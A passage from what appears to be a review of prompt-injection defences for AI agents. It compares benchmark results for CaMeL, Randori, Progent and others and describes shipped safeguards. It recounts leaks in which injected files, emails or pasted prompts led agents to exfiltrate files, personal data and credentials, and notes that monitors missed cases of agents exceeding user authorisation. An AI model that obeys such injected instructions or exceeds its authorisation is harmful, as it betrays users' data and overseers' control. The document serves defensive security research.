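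| Agent | Model | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 65.0% ± 6.7 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% ± 20.0 | 63.4% ± 6.8 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% ± 6.2 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 60.2% ± 7.2 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 56.2% ± 6.8 | 0 of 432 |
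| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% ± 7.4 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30.0% ± 8.1 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% ± 7.9 | 0 of 357 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori, which always enforces its labels, matches the utility of CaMeL with its policies turned off. Turning the policies on roughly halved CaMeL's utility. With no attacker present, the number of runs it completed out of 48 fell from 32 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5.

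Randori matches CaMeL only roughly. The test had just 16 tasks, so the intervals extend about 20 points either way, and the test could easily miss a real ten-point difference. Under attack with MiMo-v2.5, Randori scored almost 13 points lower than CaMeL without policies, and the two intervals barely overlap. Many of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, and the table counts only the runs that finished.

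Endorsement explains part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL. Three of the tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which the labels block without endorsement. Removing endorsement lowered Randori's score by 10 to 13 points, but it still did much better than CaMeL with policies. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

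The researchers divided the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks into two groups. In 97 pairs, a sensible plan for the user's task doesn't contain the call the attacker needs. A plan to summarize recent payments, for instance, contains no call that sends money. Planning before reading is usually enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the plan contains a suitable call, so an attack could succeed by changing the call's arguments. Both of Randori's failures, the payments from a tampered file, came from one of these 47 pairs.

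CaMeL's policies made little measurable difference to security. CaMeL let through five of 622 attacks without them and none with them. Two of the five used the loop that accepts any instruction, and three were among the 47 harder pairs. (The paper's text cites "138/141" as an example of injections getting through, but its table counts attacks that CaMeL resisted.) AgentDojo's stock attacks probably seldom fooled these models anyway, so the test is weak evidence of how much the policies would help against an attacker who adapts. Even a perfect score on the 47 harder pairs is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7.6%.

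Other systems also complete fewer tasks under strict policies. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, an agent that enforces comparable rules through the programming language Haskell. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observe that many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow, and suggest asking the user to confirm those flows.

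### Independent tests of CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL's own headline figures look much better. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded. This seven-point loss doesn't contradict the halving in Garby and colleagues' reruns, because they used a different model and set of tasks. The loss is likely to depend heavily on the tasks and on how strict the policies are.

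*The Devil is in the Context* reports a less favorable result on newly written test cases. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks. Because PromptArmor is a filter, it may also do much worse against adaptive attacks.

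Narisetty and colleagues compare CaMeL, FIDES and Progent in one table, but they take the figures from each system's own paper. They ran only Progent themselves. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent, but they have to rewrite the agent to use CaMeL and adopt FIDES's planner to use FIDES.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every injection task in its suite, and ran the whole test three times. The adaptive attack presented the malicious step to the rule-writing model as a routine, pre-authorised part of the job.

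| Suite | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent with adaptive attack | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

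Progent stopped most of the attacks, but it lost half the workspace tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a defence. It also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task, to write and update its rules. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) puts the computation used by a group of defences that includes Progent at up to three times the normal amount. The measures and models differ, so the two figures give only a rough range.

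The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think disguising the instruction as routine may have made the agent itself less likely to follow it. They didn't try an attack that uses only tools the rules already permit, which would be a more direct way to bypass Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of monitor, but they call the result one small data point.

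### Tests on less predictable tasks

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because AgentDojo's tasks are easy to plan. AgentDyn's 60 user tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes 7.1 steps and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. The table shows results for two of the models. DRIFT starts from a fixed plan, as CaMeL does, but lets a second component approve departures from it.

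| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model because it runs a program written in advance, and the researchers chose only tasks for which that isn't enough. With so many tools, Progent often set the wrong rules, and these errors built up until it had blocked nearly every useful tool.

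The researchers also told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. User approval is one of the main ways these designs complete tasks that would otherwise be blocked, so the results show how the agents perform when no user is available to give it.

Meta SecAlign did best on this benchmark, completing 55% of tasks with an attack success rate of 9%. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence. But they tested with only one stock attack, and Nasr and colleagues had already defeated the same model with adaptive attacks.

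Coding agents raise a different difficulty. For *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks in which an agent works in a terminal and does everything through one tool, which runs shell commands. The agent uses this tool to read files, install software and contact servers. A rule that allows or forbids the tool by name would allow all of these actions or none, so a monitor has to work out what each command will do.

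*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) also calls for benchmarks with longer tasks and changing environments. It argues that system-level defences remain worthwhile even when a model or a person still makes some decisions, because the system can give them a narrow, structured choice instead of an attacker's raw text. Companies have mostly taken this mixed approach in their products.

### What companies have shipped

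OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The large developers now describe several layers of defence, some enforced by ordinary code and others dependent on a model's judgement.

| System | Enforced by code | Decided by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Which sites the agent may act on; which addresses it may construct; confirmation before visiting listed sensitive sites | Which sites are relevant to the task; whether each action serves the user's goal |
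| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Removal of live web access, Agent Mode and other features | How to treat instructions in the material it can still read |
| Claude Code | Limits on files and network access when the sandbox is on | Whether to allow an action in auto mode; whether a tool's output looks hostile |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine, a choice of shared folders and a network filter | Whether to follow instructions in those folders |
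| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | Labels, and a check before each tool call | What the hidden text means, when the quarantined model reads it |

Google says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design of its browser agent. But the agent's main planning model reads web pages, so an injection can still reach it. Google instead isolates a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it.

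Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Data can pass only to sites on the second list. A model isolated from page content decides which sites belong on each list, and the browser enforces the lists. The first release tracked only the second list. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the critic, the limits on sites and human approval as the three main protections.

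Claude Code's auto mode has a similar reviewer, a classifier that, according to Anthropic, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations. Text injected into a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a compromised agent can't use explanations to influence it, but an attacker's words can still reach it inside a command. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

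Hiding the outputs has a drawback that labels would avoid. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search result or invented it. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for resistance to injection.

Claude Code and Cowork also restrict what the agent can access, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder and denies network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so in this case the restrictions made the product easier to use. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user shares. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside but kept code execution inside.

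OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding agent, has a comparable sandbox with network access off by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Out-of-Band Prompt Injection Defences*, notes that Codex doesn't track which data is untrusted. Developers can add scripts that check tool calls, but as of July 2026 these ran reliably only for shell commands, so file edits and most MCP calls could bypass them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts what ChatGPT can do from the start of a conversation. It removes live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads, among other features. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

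Willison (2026) praises Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on a model to block the route for sending data to an attacker. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Even with Lockdown Mode on, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong.

Of these systems, only Microsoft's experimental FIDES feature labels the data itself. Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calling when all inputs come from one trusted source or the agent has no sensitive tools, because the checks add work to every call.

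### Two documented leaks

The first leak went through Cowork's network filter. Someone outside Anthropic reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them using that key. The filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has to contact to work.

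The dual-LLM pattern would have kept the file's instructions from reaching the planner and adding an upload to the plan. CaMeL's labels could also have stopped the upload, with a policy that rejects account keys from untrusted files. A list of permitted sites was not enough because the attacker and the user had accounts on the same site. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had described the same weakness in sandboxes that permit email, where an injection can make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

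Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's session token. Like ceLLMate, the proxy examines the request as well as its destination. The fix closes this route but doesn't stop Claude from following instructions in a shared file.

Outside researchers reported the second attack, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, in 2025. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces the email they used. The email looks like a message about a company restructuring, but it contains instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system" on a public site. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source about new employees.

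A fixed plan might not have prevented this. The user asked for every relevant source, so the plan could reasonably have included opening pages mentioned in the emails, and the attacker only needed the URL to contain the data. A confidentiality label would have stopped it, because the name and address came from a private mailbox and the monitor would have blocked anything derived from them from being sent to a public site. Withdrawing web access after the first email would also have worked, but the assistant could then have used only the emails for its research.

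OpenAI's countermeasure, Safe Url, is designed to detect when a web address would carry information from the conversation to a third party. If it detects this, it blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent. OpenAI intends the guarantee to cover only leaks through the address itself that the user wouldn't notice. It doesn't promise that the page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions.

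Separating trusted from untrusted text doesn't help if the user supplies the attack. In February 2026, a member of Anthropic's security team persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude followed the instruction in 24 of 25 runs. A planner would have treated the prompt as a legitimate request, and an integrity label would have marked it as trusted. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access work in such cases. I think a confidentiality label on the credentials would work too, since the check doesn't depend on who gave the instruction.

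### Who writes the policies

Microsoft's framework leaves most of the labeling and rule-setting to the developer. For the agent that sorts GitHub bug reports, the developer marks the text of each report as untrusted, sets its confidentiality according to whether the project is public, and states what each sensitive tool will accept. This takes only a few lines per tool, but someone has to repeat it for every new tool or data source. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at the labeling step. A single email may have a trustworthy header and an untrustworthy body, and they found too little guidance on assigning labels in every system they surveyed.

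A model can write rules for each request, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every task. Progent works this way, and AgentDyn shows how badly the rules can fit when there are many tools. In Randori, the planning model also chooses which values to endorse, and both successful attacks depended on such a choice.

Companies that sell agents supply default policies and let customers adjust them. Users can edit what auto mode's classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows, but the rest of its instructions are fixed. By default it trusts only the project the user is working on, and it has more than 20 rules for blocking actions. For Lockdown Mode, administrators choose which apps remain available and which actions each app may take. Businesses using Chrome can apply their existing rules against data loss to the agent.

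Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Users often respond by writing very broad permissions. Claude Code therefore drops any saved rule that it recognises as allowing arbitrary code to run, such as blanket shell access, when someone turns on auto mode.

The policy files also need protection from attackers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project run code on a developer's computer before the developer had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, the project's settings file contained a command for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code loaded the file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. It now waits for the developer's answer before reading a project's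 settings.
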